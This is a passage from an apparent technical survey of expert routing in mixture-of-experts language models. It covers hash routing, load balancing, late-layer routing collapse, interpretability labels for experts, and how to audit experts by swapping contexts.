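| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 61 | 3 dense |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43 | 3 with hash routing |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61 | 3 with hash routing |

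Dai and colleagues kept the first layer of their 16-billion-parameter model dense because they saw the load across experts even out especially slowly there. They give no measurements, but the observation agrees with OLMoE, where routing in layer 0 took the longest to settle. A learned router can still work in the first layer, since Dai and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter models had one. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) also keeps the first feed-forward network dense, although it balances the load with bias adjustments. DeepSeek-AI kept the first three layers of DeepSeek-V3 dense without explaining why.

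*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) puts experts in every layer but uses hash routing in the first three. The Flash version selects 6 of 256 routed experts for each token and the Pro version 6 of 384, and both add one shared expert. Hash routing uses a fixed table, with no router to train, so it would avoid the slow balancing that Dai and colleagues saw. That may be why the developers chose it, but the description of the architecture gives no reason for the change. The comparison with the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, does not isolate the effect of hash routing, because the developers also changed the attention mechanism, the connections between layers, the optimizer and the training data. They write that they kept many components after only preliminary validation, to reduce risk.

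DeepSeek-V4 is still useful evidence that a model can be strong even when token identity alone determines its experts in the first 5% to 7% of its layers. The Pro version scored 90.1% on MMLU before any fine-tuning, compared with 87.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and a system built on DeepSeek-V4 earned full marks on the 2025 Putnam mathematics competition with formal proofs.

Learned routers in the first layers can respond to context. In the first layer of Qwen3.5, whose router is learned, the same token kept only about 6.6 of its 8 experts between different programs, whereas hash routing always gives a token the same experts. DeepSeek-V4's use of hash routing in its first layers suggests that a model may lose little when early routing ignores context. Attention and the experts themselves still use context in those layers.

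Dense first layers also complicate comparisons between models. The first router comes after one round of attention in Qwen3, two in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and four in DeepSeek-R1, so it has access to a different amount of context in each model. Layer 7, counting from 0, contains the eighth router in Qwen3 but the fifth in DeepSeek-R1. Researchers can align models by rounds of attention, by router order or by share of total depth, and the choice may change where a peak in context-sensitivity appears.

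DeepSeek-V4's developers designed its first three layers to route each token by its identity alone. A test that compares the same token in different texts would therefore find perfect overlap in those layers, then a drop in the next layer, layer 3, if the learned router there used any context at all. The curve would match the common account of early and late routing, but only because of this design choice.

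### Late layers that use the same experts for every prompt

In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, a text's subject can make almost no difference to which experts the model uses. Wang and colleagues compared a 411-token question from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, with a 2,500-token Wikipedia passage on the history of Wimbledon. They counted how often each expert was active while the model read each text, and the counts for the two texts were nearly identical in the deeper layers. The counts diverged as the model wrote its answer to the exam question, and they diverged sooner in the later layers.

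Their pruning test, mentioned earlier, shows how far this convergence extends. They chose which 12 of the 32 experts to keep by running a single hand-written paragraph through the model, yet disabling the other 20 in the last two layers raised the prediction loss on prompts by less than 10%. But the loss rose substantially on answers, whether gpt-oss-20b or another model had written them. The disabled experts therefore matter mainly for generated text.

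The size of this contrast depends partly on measuring the rise in loss as a percentage. The same absolute rise is a larger percentage when the starting loss is lower, and loss is usually lower on generated answers than on prompts. If pruning added 0.25 to a loss of 3.0 on prompts and to a loss of 0.5 on answers, the increases would be 8% and 50%. The choice of unit would not affect the expert counts, which differ between prompt and answer even without pruning.

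Wang and colleagues suggest that late hidden states represent the coming output more than the text the model has read. Whatever the question, answers from gpt-oss-20b begin with a standard formula followed by a phrase such as "We need to". If the final hidden states already encode this opening, they will be similar for all prompts, and the routers will make similar choices.

Two comparisons support the idea. Wang and colleagues found no comparable collapse in a version of Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 that follows instructions but does not write out its reasoning first. The collapse also weakened when they removed gpt-oss-20b's chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the answer begins. The second comparison is more informative because it changes only the template, while ERNIE-4.5 differs from gpt-oss-20b in developer, architecture and training history. Even without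 the template, texts used more similar experts as depth increased.

However, the hypothesis applies only to the last token of each prompt, which predicts the first token of the answer, while the counts cover every token in the prompt. The hidden states of the hundreds of earlier tokens predict the next word of the prompt, which differs between an exam question and an article about tennis. The last expert layer may do almost nothing useful for these earlier tokens, because its output at each position can affect only the prediction at that position, and a chatbot discards its predictions of the user's words. If fine-tuning scored only the answers, it would not train the last layer to keep distinguishing one prompt from another. This would explain why the disabled experts matter for answers and not for prompts, but not why ERNIE-4.5 is different.

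Similar routing in the last layers does not necessarily mean that a model is about to produce the same output for different texts. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues repeated each input up to 12 times. Unrelated texts then used increasingly similar experts, even in models that do not normally collapse, but the outputs remained different. The researchers attribute the convergence to repetition strengthening the direction that all the hidden states share.

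The collapse matters for comparisons between studies because some record routing while a model processes a prompt and others while it generates text. Olson and colleagues used prompts in their Word-in-Context test, and Bandarkar and colleagues used existing sentences and their translations. Hayashi and colleagues recorded Qwen3.5 as it generated programs, and found that context had its strongest effect near the end of the model. If a model behaves like gpt-oss-20b, the routing of the same token in the last layers will seem insensitive to context in a prompt and more sensitive in an answer. Running both measurements on one model would show how much of the disagreement about late layers comes from this difference.

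### Tested causes and conjectures

Researchers have proposed several other reasons why routing differs between models. Few of them have direct evidence about context-sensitivity.

| Proposed cause | What researchers changed | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Load balancing over small or large batches | Only the amount of text in the calculation | Topic specialization and prediction error |
| Number of experts | Mainly the number of experts | Agreement with human ratings of words in context; prediction error |
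| Model size | Nothing on its own | No controlled result |
| Optimizer | Optimizer and balancing method together | Similarity of hidden states and of router outputs |
| Conversion from a dense model | Nothing | No controlled result |

The best-tested cause is the amount of text over which training balances the load across experts. Developers split each training batch among many GPUs, and common software computes the load-balancing loss separately on each GPU's portion, called a micro-batch, which may contain only a few sequences. The router then has to spread the tokens of almost every document evenly over all the experts. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared this loss with one that uses expert counts from the whole batch.

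Suppose a layer has four experts and sends each token to one of them (k = 1), and that half of the documents are code and half are prose. The router sends code to experts 1 and 2 and prose to experts 3 and 4, splitting each evenly. Over the whole batch, every expert receives a quarter of the tokens, so the load-balancing loss is 4 · 4 · (0.25 · 0.25) = 1, the value for perfect balance. Within a code document, experts 1 and 2 each receive half of the tokens, so the loss is 4 · 2 · (0.5 · 0.5) = 2. The loss therefore penalizes this division between code and prose only when it is computed over single documents.

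Qiu and colleagues trained models with 3.4 to 43 billion parameters. When they balanced expert load over micro-batches, each expert's share of tokens was similar across topics, and no expert was selected for more than 15% of tokens in code or mathematics. When they balanced it over the whole batch, many experts exceeded 20% in mathematics. Many of the same experts were used heavily for Chinese law, Chinese literature and general Chinese text, while others were used heavily for code. Chinese literature had more of these heavily used experts than general English did, especially in layers 17 to 24.

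Prediction also improved, with perplexity in the smallest model falling from 7.383 when balancing over 2 sequences to 7.198 when balancing over 512. To test whether this was only because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of each expert's load, Qiu and colleagues ran a control that used as many tokens as a micro-batch but drew them at random from the whole batch. Its perplexity was 7.214, so the variety of the text accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Weakening the micro-batch loss did not achieve the same result.

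DeepSeek-AI reached a similar conclusion. In a 16-billion-parameter model, experts specialized more by topic when bias adjustments balanced their load over the whole batch than when a loss balanced it within each sequence. In 1-billion-parameter models, the validation loss was 2.258 with the sequence loss and 2.253 with either the bias method or a whole-batch loss. The amount of text over which the load is balanced therefore seems to matter more for prediction than the choice between a bias and a loss. Qiu and colleagues found that the bias method, too, did much worse when it balanced over micro-batches.

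None of these experiments compared the same token in different contexts, but they suggest how balancing could affect that comparison. A per-document loss discourages routing by anything that stays constant through a document, such as its topic or language, but not by features that vary from token to token, such as the token's identity or its role in the sentence. A model trained with this loss could therefore show little difference between topics and still be sensitive to context. Qiu and colleagues think that micro-batch balancing partly explains why researchers saw routing by token rather than by topic in Mixtral and OpenMoE, but they did not retrain either model to test this.

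The effect of per-document versus whole-batch balancing on the depth pattern is also unknown. If later hidden states contain more information about a document's topic, a per-document loss should constrain later routers more than early ones, and whole-batch balancing should increase the differences between topics mostly in later layers. The timing of the change also matters, apparently because routing patterns that form early are hard to undo. When Qiu and colleagues switched to whole-batch balancing a tenth of the way through training, perplexity ended at 7.283, an improvement only slightly more than half as large as the one from using it from the start.

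Wang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the effect, based on their result that load balancing suppresses whatever all tokens in a batch share. When batches are small, what their tokens share changes from batch to batch, which could keep the router from finding directions useful for all text. They did not train models to test this.

Evidence on the number of experts is more mixed. Among the Switch Transformers, context most improved the match between routing and human judgements in the versions with 64 and 128 experts. Roller and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, since learned routing did less well relative to a fixed table as the number of experts grew. Roller and colleagues suggest that with many experts, almost any sensible way of dividing tokens among them works. Both results can hold, because a router may become more sensitive to context without improving the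 model's predictions. There is no comparable test for model size, because the large and small models in these studies also differ in training data, number of experts and developer.

The evidence that the optimizer affects the diversity of hidden states comes from two pairs of models from Wang and colleagues, in which the models trained with AdamW also used a load-balancing loss and those trained with Muon did not. DeepSeek-V3 could help separate the two factors, because DeepSeek-AI trained it with AdamW but balanced expert load mainly through bias adjustments. If tokens' hidden states in DeepSeek-V3 grow more alike with depth, as they do in gpt-oss-20b, dropping the balancing loss is not enough to keep them diverse. Neither of Wang and colleagues' pairs shows whether the optimizer affects how a token's experts vary with its context.

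Mixtral's supposed conversion from a dense model is the least supported explanation for its weak specialization. This conversion, called sparse upcycling, typically copies a trained feed-forward network into every expert and then continues training. The experts start out identical, so the router's choice makes no difference at first, and the experts may never grow very different. Wang and colleagues name upcycling as the likely reason in a single clause and cite no experiment. Micro-batch balancing would also explain the weak specialization, and so might having only 8 experts to divide the text among. Training two otherwise identical models, one from copied experts and one from scratch, would test the claim.

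### Routers with extra context

If routers make poor use of context, developers could give them more of it. *Multi-level context Modeling for consistent expert selection in Mixture-of-Experts* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single hidden state is too narrow a basis for choosing experts. Its router also uses information from nearby tokens and earlier layers.

For each token, the router compares the token's hidden state with those at a fixed number of preceding positions and picks the most similar ones. It adds their average, weighted by similarity, to the token's hidden state. It then uses this sum as the query in a second attention step, which covers hidden states from several previous layers for the current token and those before it, and scores the experts from the result. The selected experts still process the ordinary hidden state, so the extra context affects only which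 experts are selected and how their outputs are weighted. An earlier design, RMoE, also connects the routers of different layers through a small recurrent network.

The reported gains are large, but some of the comparisons are unreliable. In a small model trained on Wikipedia text that used 2 of 16 experts per token, perplexity was 25.98 with the new router and 46.96 with a standard one, a gap of about 21 points. In a separate test after 20,000 training steps, the gap was only about 1.2 points, with the new router at 27.84 and the standard one at 29.09. In a 16-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeekMoE, the error was 1.10 bits per character with the new router and 5.29 with the standard one, which is equivalent to guessing evenly among 39 characters. The model with the standard router had barely learned to predict text, so this comparison gives little evidence about the value of context.

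The 20,000-step test is more credible and also separates the two sources of context. Perplexity rose by 0.70 without information from nearby tokens and by 0.28 without information from earlier layers. Some of the benefit may come from the added parameters and computation rather than from context. A control could give the router an attention step of the same size that covers only the current token.

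Roller and colleagues removed all context from the router in one layer with 64 experts, while Huang and colleagues added context to the routers in four of eight layers, with 16 experts each. Both report better predictions. These results are compatible if extra context helps mainly when there are few experts, or if it helps at some depths and not at others. Researchers could test the second possibility by giving the extra context to one layer's router at a time and comparing the gains.

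## What depth means for interpreting a single expert

Someone who says an expert "closes brackets in LaTeX" is claiming both that the router selects it at certain points in a text and that its output then makes closing brackets more likely. If routing depended only on token identity, a list of tokens would be enough to describe when the router selects the expert. Where context also matters, a list that fits the texts a researcher sampled can fail on others. Because the influence of context changes with depth, the evidence needed to support a description should depend on the expert's layer.

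### Labels written by a language model

*The Expert Strikes Back*, by Herbst, Wermter and Lee, labels hundreds of experts automatically, in 8 layers of OLMoE and 3 layers each of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The procedure first finds text in which an expert has a large effect. Selection alone does not guarantee this, because a selected expert may output a vector close to zero. The score of expert e on token x is therefore

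g_e(x) · ‖E_e(x)‖

where g_e is the router's weight and E_e is the expert's output. The product is the length of the vector that the expert adds to the hidden state. With a weight of 0.4 and an output of length 5, the score is 2. With a weight of 0.1 and an output of length 30, it is 3.

Herbst and colleagues split 2 million tokens of text into 32-token passages and, for each expert, kept the 40 passages in which it scored highest on any token. They gave a language model 20 of these passages, along with the next tokens that the expert's output favoured most, and had it write a label of 3 to 12 words. A second model then used the label to judge which of 20 new passages fit it. Half of these came from the expert's top 40 and half from the top 40s of other experts in the same layer.

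The result is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accepted passages that belong to the expert) with recall (the share of the expert's passages that the model accepts):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Most experts scored above 0.8 in all the sampled layers, and those in Qwen3 often scored above 0.9. The test is easier than these scores suggest, because accepting all 20 passages would give an F1 of 0.67, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. The expert's passages also come from the top 40 of about 62,500, so a label can score well by describing the expert's most extreme cases while missing most of what it usually does.

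Herbst and colleagues also tested whether the labels predict an expert's effect on the output. They took ten experts from each of layers 4, 9 and 14 of OLMoE and had a language model write sentences based only on the labels. Each sentence had a word that should trigger the expert and a target word the expert should promote. For an expert labelled with role-playing games, for example, "add your Strength" should lead to "modifier".

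In most cases, the expert was among the eight largest contributors to the target word. But the router selects only eight experts, so this shows little more than that the router selected that expert. On sentences written for other experts, the expert was not among the eight 80% of the time. A router that ignored the text and used all experts equally would leave it out for 87.5% of tokens. The contrast between matching and non-matching sentences is still good evidence that the labels are informative, but weaker evidence of causation, because the researchers calculated each expert's direct contribution and did not test the effect of removing it.

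### From word pieces to formatting

The labels suggest that experts' roles change progressively with depth. Herbst and colleagues describe early experts that complete words from their pieces, middle ones that continue grammatical constructions, deeper ones that supply subject knowledge, and late ones that enforce formatting. In OLMoE, an expert in layer 1 handles chemical endings such as "amine", and one in layer 15, the last, closes LaTeX brackets.

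They call this a loose hierarchy, and some examples don't fit it well. Their example of subject knowledge, an expert for legal and patent text, is in layer 4 of OLMoE's 16. The labels for ERNIE-4.5 are better evidence because they allow a comparison within one model. At least half of the 64 labels in layer 4 mention parts of words, such as syllables in the middle of proper nouns. Labels in layer 15 more often describe whole words by their role, such as adverbs of probability or nouns for locations.

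The researchers also measured specialization in OLMoE without labels. They grouped the vocabulary into clusters of similar tokens and compared each expert's mix of clusters with the average for its layer. A score of 0 means the two mixes are identical, and 1 means they share no clusters. Input specialization uses the tokens that the router sends to the expert, while output specialization uses the tokens that the expert's output makes more likely.

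Input specialization rises early in the model and again, more strongly, in the middle layers, while output specialization rises sharply in the late layers. Part of the late rise may come from the method, which treats an expert's output as if it were the model's final prediction. Herbst and colleagues note that this is unreliable in early layers.

The second rise in input specialization can be consistent with the common account that token identity matters less in the middle layers, although the two seem to conflict. If a router sent "cell" to one expert in biology texts and to another in texts about prisons, each expert could still receive a distinctive mix of words, because the surrounding vocabulary also differs.

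The late rise was largest with 5,000 small clusters, which the researchers take as evidence that late experts perform narrow tasks rather than cover broad subjects. But splitting a cluster can never lower this kind of score. If an expert receives only "bee" while the layer as a whole receives "bee" and "wolf" equally, the score reflects that difference when the two words are in separate clusters, but not when they share an animal cluster. The low scores with 10 broad clusters are therefore better evidence against broad subject experts than the high scores with 5,000.

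Three OLMoE experts show why a description may need the output as well as the input. The specialization scores are for 5,000 clusters.

| Layer and expert | Label, shortened | F1 | Input specialization | Output specialization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, expert 60 | Names and places from non-Western cultures | 0.88 | 0.176 | 0.130 |
| Layer 14, expert 59 | Mechanics of role-playing games | 0.82 | 0.102 | 0.417 |
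| Layer 15, expert 17 | Closing LaTeX brackets | 1.00 | 0.065 | 0.349 |

The games expert mostly receives words such as "and", "of" and "into", at points where a game term is likely to follow. A reader who saw only a list of its tokens would conclude that it handles function words. The layer 9 expert's role is mostly clear from its tokens, which are fragments of names.

### Unrelated features in one expert

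In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue that a single topic cannot describe most experts. The narrow topics and constructions in text far outnumber a layer's experts, so each expert must handle several. The authors expect an expert's topics to be unrelated, because topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other, and because load balancing over small batches tends to spread the related topics of a single document across different experts.

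To test this, they split hidden states into features with sparse autoencoders, as Olson and colleagues did for DeepSeek-R1. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted its selection, described each feature in words, and grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert with a single topic would have all its features in one cluster, while 20 features placed at random would fall into 50 · (1 − 0.98²⁰) = 16.6 clusters on average. The experts' features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE.

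An expert's features are therefore more closely related than they would be by chance, but they cover far more than one cluster. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, for example, one expert responds to words for bruises, names of electronic components and the ends of brand names.

The cluster count may overstate the disorder, because a coherent subject such as medicine could easily occupy several of 50 clusters. The method also assigns each feature to only one expert, so an expert that ranks second for many related features is assigned none of them, and less related ones take their place. The researchers counted clusters only in the deepest layer they tested in each model, so the result doesn't show whether early experts are more coherent.

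The RouterInterp labelling method uses 45 features per expert. For each feature, a language model receives passages in which the feature is active and the router selects the expert, and others in which the feature is active but the router does not select the expert. The model combines its findings into one description. Another model tests the description on 15 passages with tokens routed to the expert and 85 without.

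| Basis of the description | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Features (RouterInterp) | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Passages with the largest outputs (Herbst and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Accepting every passage | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The F1 scores of Herbst and colleagues' labels fall from above 0.8 to below 0.4 in the new test, partly because it mixes passages in different proportions. If a label fits 80% of an expert's passages and 20% of the others, its F1 is 0.80 when the expert's passages make up half the test but 0.55 when they make up 15%. The new test also includes ordinary routed tokens, not just those with the largest outputs, and its judge rejects loose matches. The labels of 19% of the OLMoE experts were so narrow that they scored zero.

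### Token lists in early and middle layers

Whether token lists work better in early layers depends on the test. Lasy and colleagues report F1 scores for five layers of gpt-oss-20b from two kinds of test. One is the test of descriptions above. The other predicts, token by token, whether the router selects an expert, using either counts over the whole vocabulary or up to 128 features per token.

| Layer | Description: token list | Description: features | Prediction: token counts | Prediction: counts of token pairs | Prediction: features |
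|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.295 | 0.531 | 0.472 | 0.535 | 0.569 |
| 8 | 0.300 | 0.509 | 0.442 | 0.511 | 0.702 |
| 12 | 0.278 | 0.456 | 0.296 | 0.356 | 0.730 |
| 16 | 0.305 | 0.516 | 0.343 | 0.406 | 0.439 |
| 20 | 0.315 | 0.448 | 0.369 | 0.411 | 0.789 |

Token lists score about the same as descriptions of an expert at every depth, only slightly above the 0.26 for accepting every passage. This is probably because each list contains the expert's most frequent tokens, many of which are common words that other experts also receive. A passage counts as a match if any of its marked tokens is on the list, so common words produce many false matches.

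Token counts are a better test, and they predict routing best in the early layers. Their score falls from 0.472 in layer 4 to 0.296 in layer 12 and then partly recovers. Features improve on token counts by only 0.10 in layer 4 but by 0.43 in layer 12, so token identity leaves out much more of what determines which experts are selected in layer 12. Features probably score low in layer 16 because the autoencoder reconstructs hidden states worst there.

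Adding the previous token raises the score by 0.04 to 0.07 at every depth. Most of the missing information in layer 12 must therefore come from something other than the previous token, although rare token pairs make these counts less reliable.

These figures support the common account up to the middle of gpt-oss-20b, and the late recovery fits other evidence that surface features regain some influence near the end of a model. But depth alone does not determine how useful a token list is. In layer 11 of OLMoE, token counts predict routing with an F1 of 0.564, higher than at any tested depth of gpt-oss-20b, even though both models select an eighth of their experts. This agrees with the strong vocabulary specialization that Muennighoff and colleagues found in OLMoE.

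### One problem, different writers

The writer of a text can affect which experts a model uses as much as the text's content does. Wang and colleagues took 60 AI models' solutions to 30 mathematics competition problems and recorded which experts three mixture-of-experts models used to process them. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the tokens, then compared these sets using Jaccard similarity.

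Expert use was only about 60% similar between different writers' solutions to the same problem. The similarity was about the same between one writer's solutions to different problems, and much higher between one writer's repeated solutions to the same problem. This pattern held in all layers, so expert use did not depend mainly on the problem at any depth.

The 60% similarity is hard to judge without knowing how similar two random sets would be. If a solution used all experts equally, its set would contain 80% of them, and two random sets of that size would have a similarity of 67% (0.64/0.96). If 40% of the experts handled 80% of the tokens, two random sets would have a similarity of only 25%. The comparison between writers and problems doesn't depend on this baseline. But all 30 problems come from competition mathematics, so the result doesn't show that a writer's style matters as much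 as the difference between mathematics and, say, law.

Passages from a single source can mislead someone labelling an expert. An expert that seems to handle geometry may instead be responding to how the model that wrote the passages sets out its proofs. Collecting passages from several writers would reduce this risk.

### Expert, feature set, path or neuron set

Researchers disagree about whether the expert is the right unit to describe. Describing experts is practical because developers can remove, steer or monitor an expert without training another network. Herbst and colleagues add that the neurons inside experts are easier to interpret than those in dense models. Across 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and types of code, a single neuron from an expert usually identified a concept better than a single neuron from a dense model. However, they chose the best expert and layer for each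 concept, which gave the mixture-of-experts models more chances of a good match.

The cluster result describes which tokens an expert receives, not what it does to them, so a label for the expert may still be defensible. An expert may receive many unrelated tokens but change the hidden state substantially for only a few of them. The tokens could also look unrelated and still need the same operation. Lasy and colleagues raise this possibility but leave it open. Testing it would require comparing what an expert does to tokens from different clusters.

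Supporters favor feature sets because they predict selection best and keep an expert's unrelated uses apart. But feature sets make descriptions long. Going from 25 to 45 features added about 90 tokens to the average description and raised its score by only about 0.03. Feature sets also depend on the quality of the autoencoder. Supporters can reply that a short label is convenient but wrong for an expert with many uses.

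Expert paths may allow finer distinctions than single experts. The groups of tokens that Ye and colleagues found on shared paths seem more coherent than the mixed uses of single experts, and Lasy and colleagues also suggest that paths may be easier to interpret. Complete paths are almost unique, so a useful description would have to cover only part of a path. Path descriptions have not yet been tested on held-out data the way expert labels have.

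Zhou and colleagues propose grouping neurons across experts by taking the top contributors for each domain. In six models, samples from one domain shared 58% to 74% of the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. The neurons are concentrated in certain experts, but the choice of experts explains only part of the difference. If every expert had ranked its neurons in the same order for all domains, the overlap between domains would have been 29% to 49%. Two domains can therefore use largely different neurons in the same expert.

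They also showed that the models depend on these neurons. Removing the 10% most important for code reduced scores on two programming benchmarks to 0.4% or less in all six models, while removing the 10% least important overall changed those scores by no more than five points. They tested each altered model only on tasks from the matching domain, so the experiment does not show whether other abilities survived. The overlaps are averages over all layers, so they do not show whether neuron sets are more useful at some depths than at others.

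Neuron sets are also hard to interpret. In Qwen3, 6.25% of a layer is 6,144 neurons, and the researcher has to choose the domains in advance, so the method is poorly suited to finding unexpected functions. It can still locate what to remove or preserve more precisely than an expert label can.

The best unit of interpretation depends on the purpose. Feature sets have the strongest evidence for predicting when a router selects an expert, while neuron sets have the strongest evidence for predicting what a model loses when part of it is removed. A short label for an expert is a reasonable summary if it still fits when the context changes, but none of these tests checks that directly.

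### The context-swap check

The check keeps a token fixed, changes the text before it and records whether the router still selects the expert. An ordinary held-out test is not enough. Suppose an auditor studies two experts, one in an early layer and one in a middle layer, and labels both "colons" because colons dominate their token lists. The sample is mostly Python code, and 900 of its 1,000 colons introduce type annotations.

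| Use of the colon | Number in the sample | Router selects the early expert | Router selects the middle expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type annotation | 900 | 94% | 95% |
| Before a clause | 50 | 94% | 4% |
| Clock time | 50 | 94% | 2% |
| All colons in the sample | 1,000 | 94% | 86% |
| Average with equal weight for each use | | 94% | 34% |

On new text of the same kind, the label correctly predicts selection for 94% of colons at the early expert and 86% at the middle one, so both labels seem to pass. When the swap gives each use equal weight, the early expert's label still holds, but the middle expert's label fails because the router almost never selects that expert outside type annotations. The colon's three uses in Qwen3 show that real routers can behave like the router at the middle expert.

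The auditor might now change the second label to "colons in type annotations", but this needs a further check with the same context but a different token. If the router also selects the expert for the arrow that marks a Python function's return type, the expert handles type annotations more generally. If it selects the expert only for the colon, both the token and the context matter.

The swapped texts should also separate possible causes. The colon follows a digit both in a clock time and in "a ratio of 3:1". If the router treats these two colons alike and differently from others, it may be responding to the digit rather than to the idea of time. The texts need to be natural too, since an unusual context could itself change the selection. Wang and colleagues found that routers become less confident when the words of a text are shuffled or reversed.

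The check is worth running in early layers too. One of the failed labels in *The Expert Strikes Back* belongs to an expert in layer 1 of OLMoE, the model's second layer. The label described word endings in brands and technical terms and scored 0.38, but the expert responds to whatever follows certain word beginnings, such as "up", "off" and "we". Putting the same ending after a different beginning would have exposed the mistake.

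### Auditing a model through its experts

Current descriptions of experts are too inaccurate for an auditor to learn what a model is doing by watching a few labelled experts alone. In one version of the RouterInterp test on gpt-oss-20b, the description failed to fit the passage about a third of the time when the router had selected the expert (average recall 0.64), and the router had selected the expert in fewer than half of the cases where the description did fit (average precision 0.47). An inactive expert is therefore poor evidence that the model is not processing the topic in its label.

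The auditor also has to record routing while the model writes. Wang and colleagues gave the model Ling-mini pairs of requests, such as to explain one concept in plain and in mathematical language. Expert use was nearly identical for both prompts in every pair. As the answers grew longer, it diverged sharply for some pairs and stayed similar for others, and the researchers could not tell from the prompts which pairs would diverge. Labels based on prompts alone are especially risky for late experts, whose roles often show mainly in their output.

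Removing an expert can show that a behaviour depends on it, but not that the expert does nothing else. Lasy and colleagues make this point about research in which disabling a small set of experts switched a model's safety refusals on or off. An auditor who finds such a set should also test unrelated abilities before calling them "refusal experts".

Labels can also become outdated during training. Zhou and colleagues compared how models rank their neurons by importance before and after supervised fine-tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. The correlation was 0.97 for OLMoE and 0.85 for Instella, another open model. The rankings of whole experts changed less, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.91, so an expert can keep its overall importance while the importance of the neurons inside it shifts. Later training stages changed the rankings little. An auditor can therefore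 reuse labels from a fine-tuned model more safely than labels from its base model, but should repeat the context swaps on the model that people will use.
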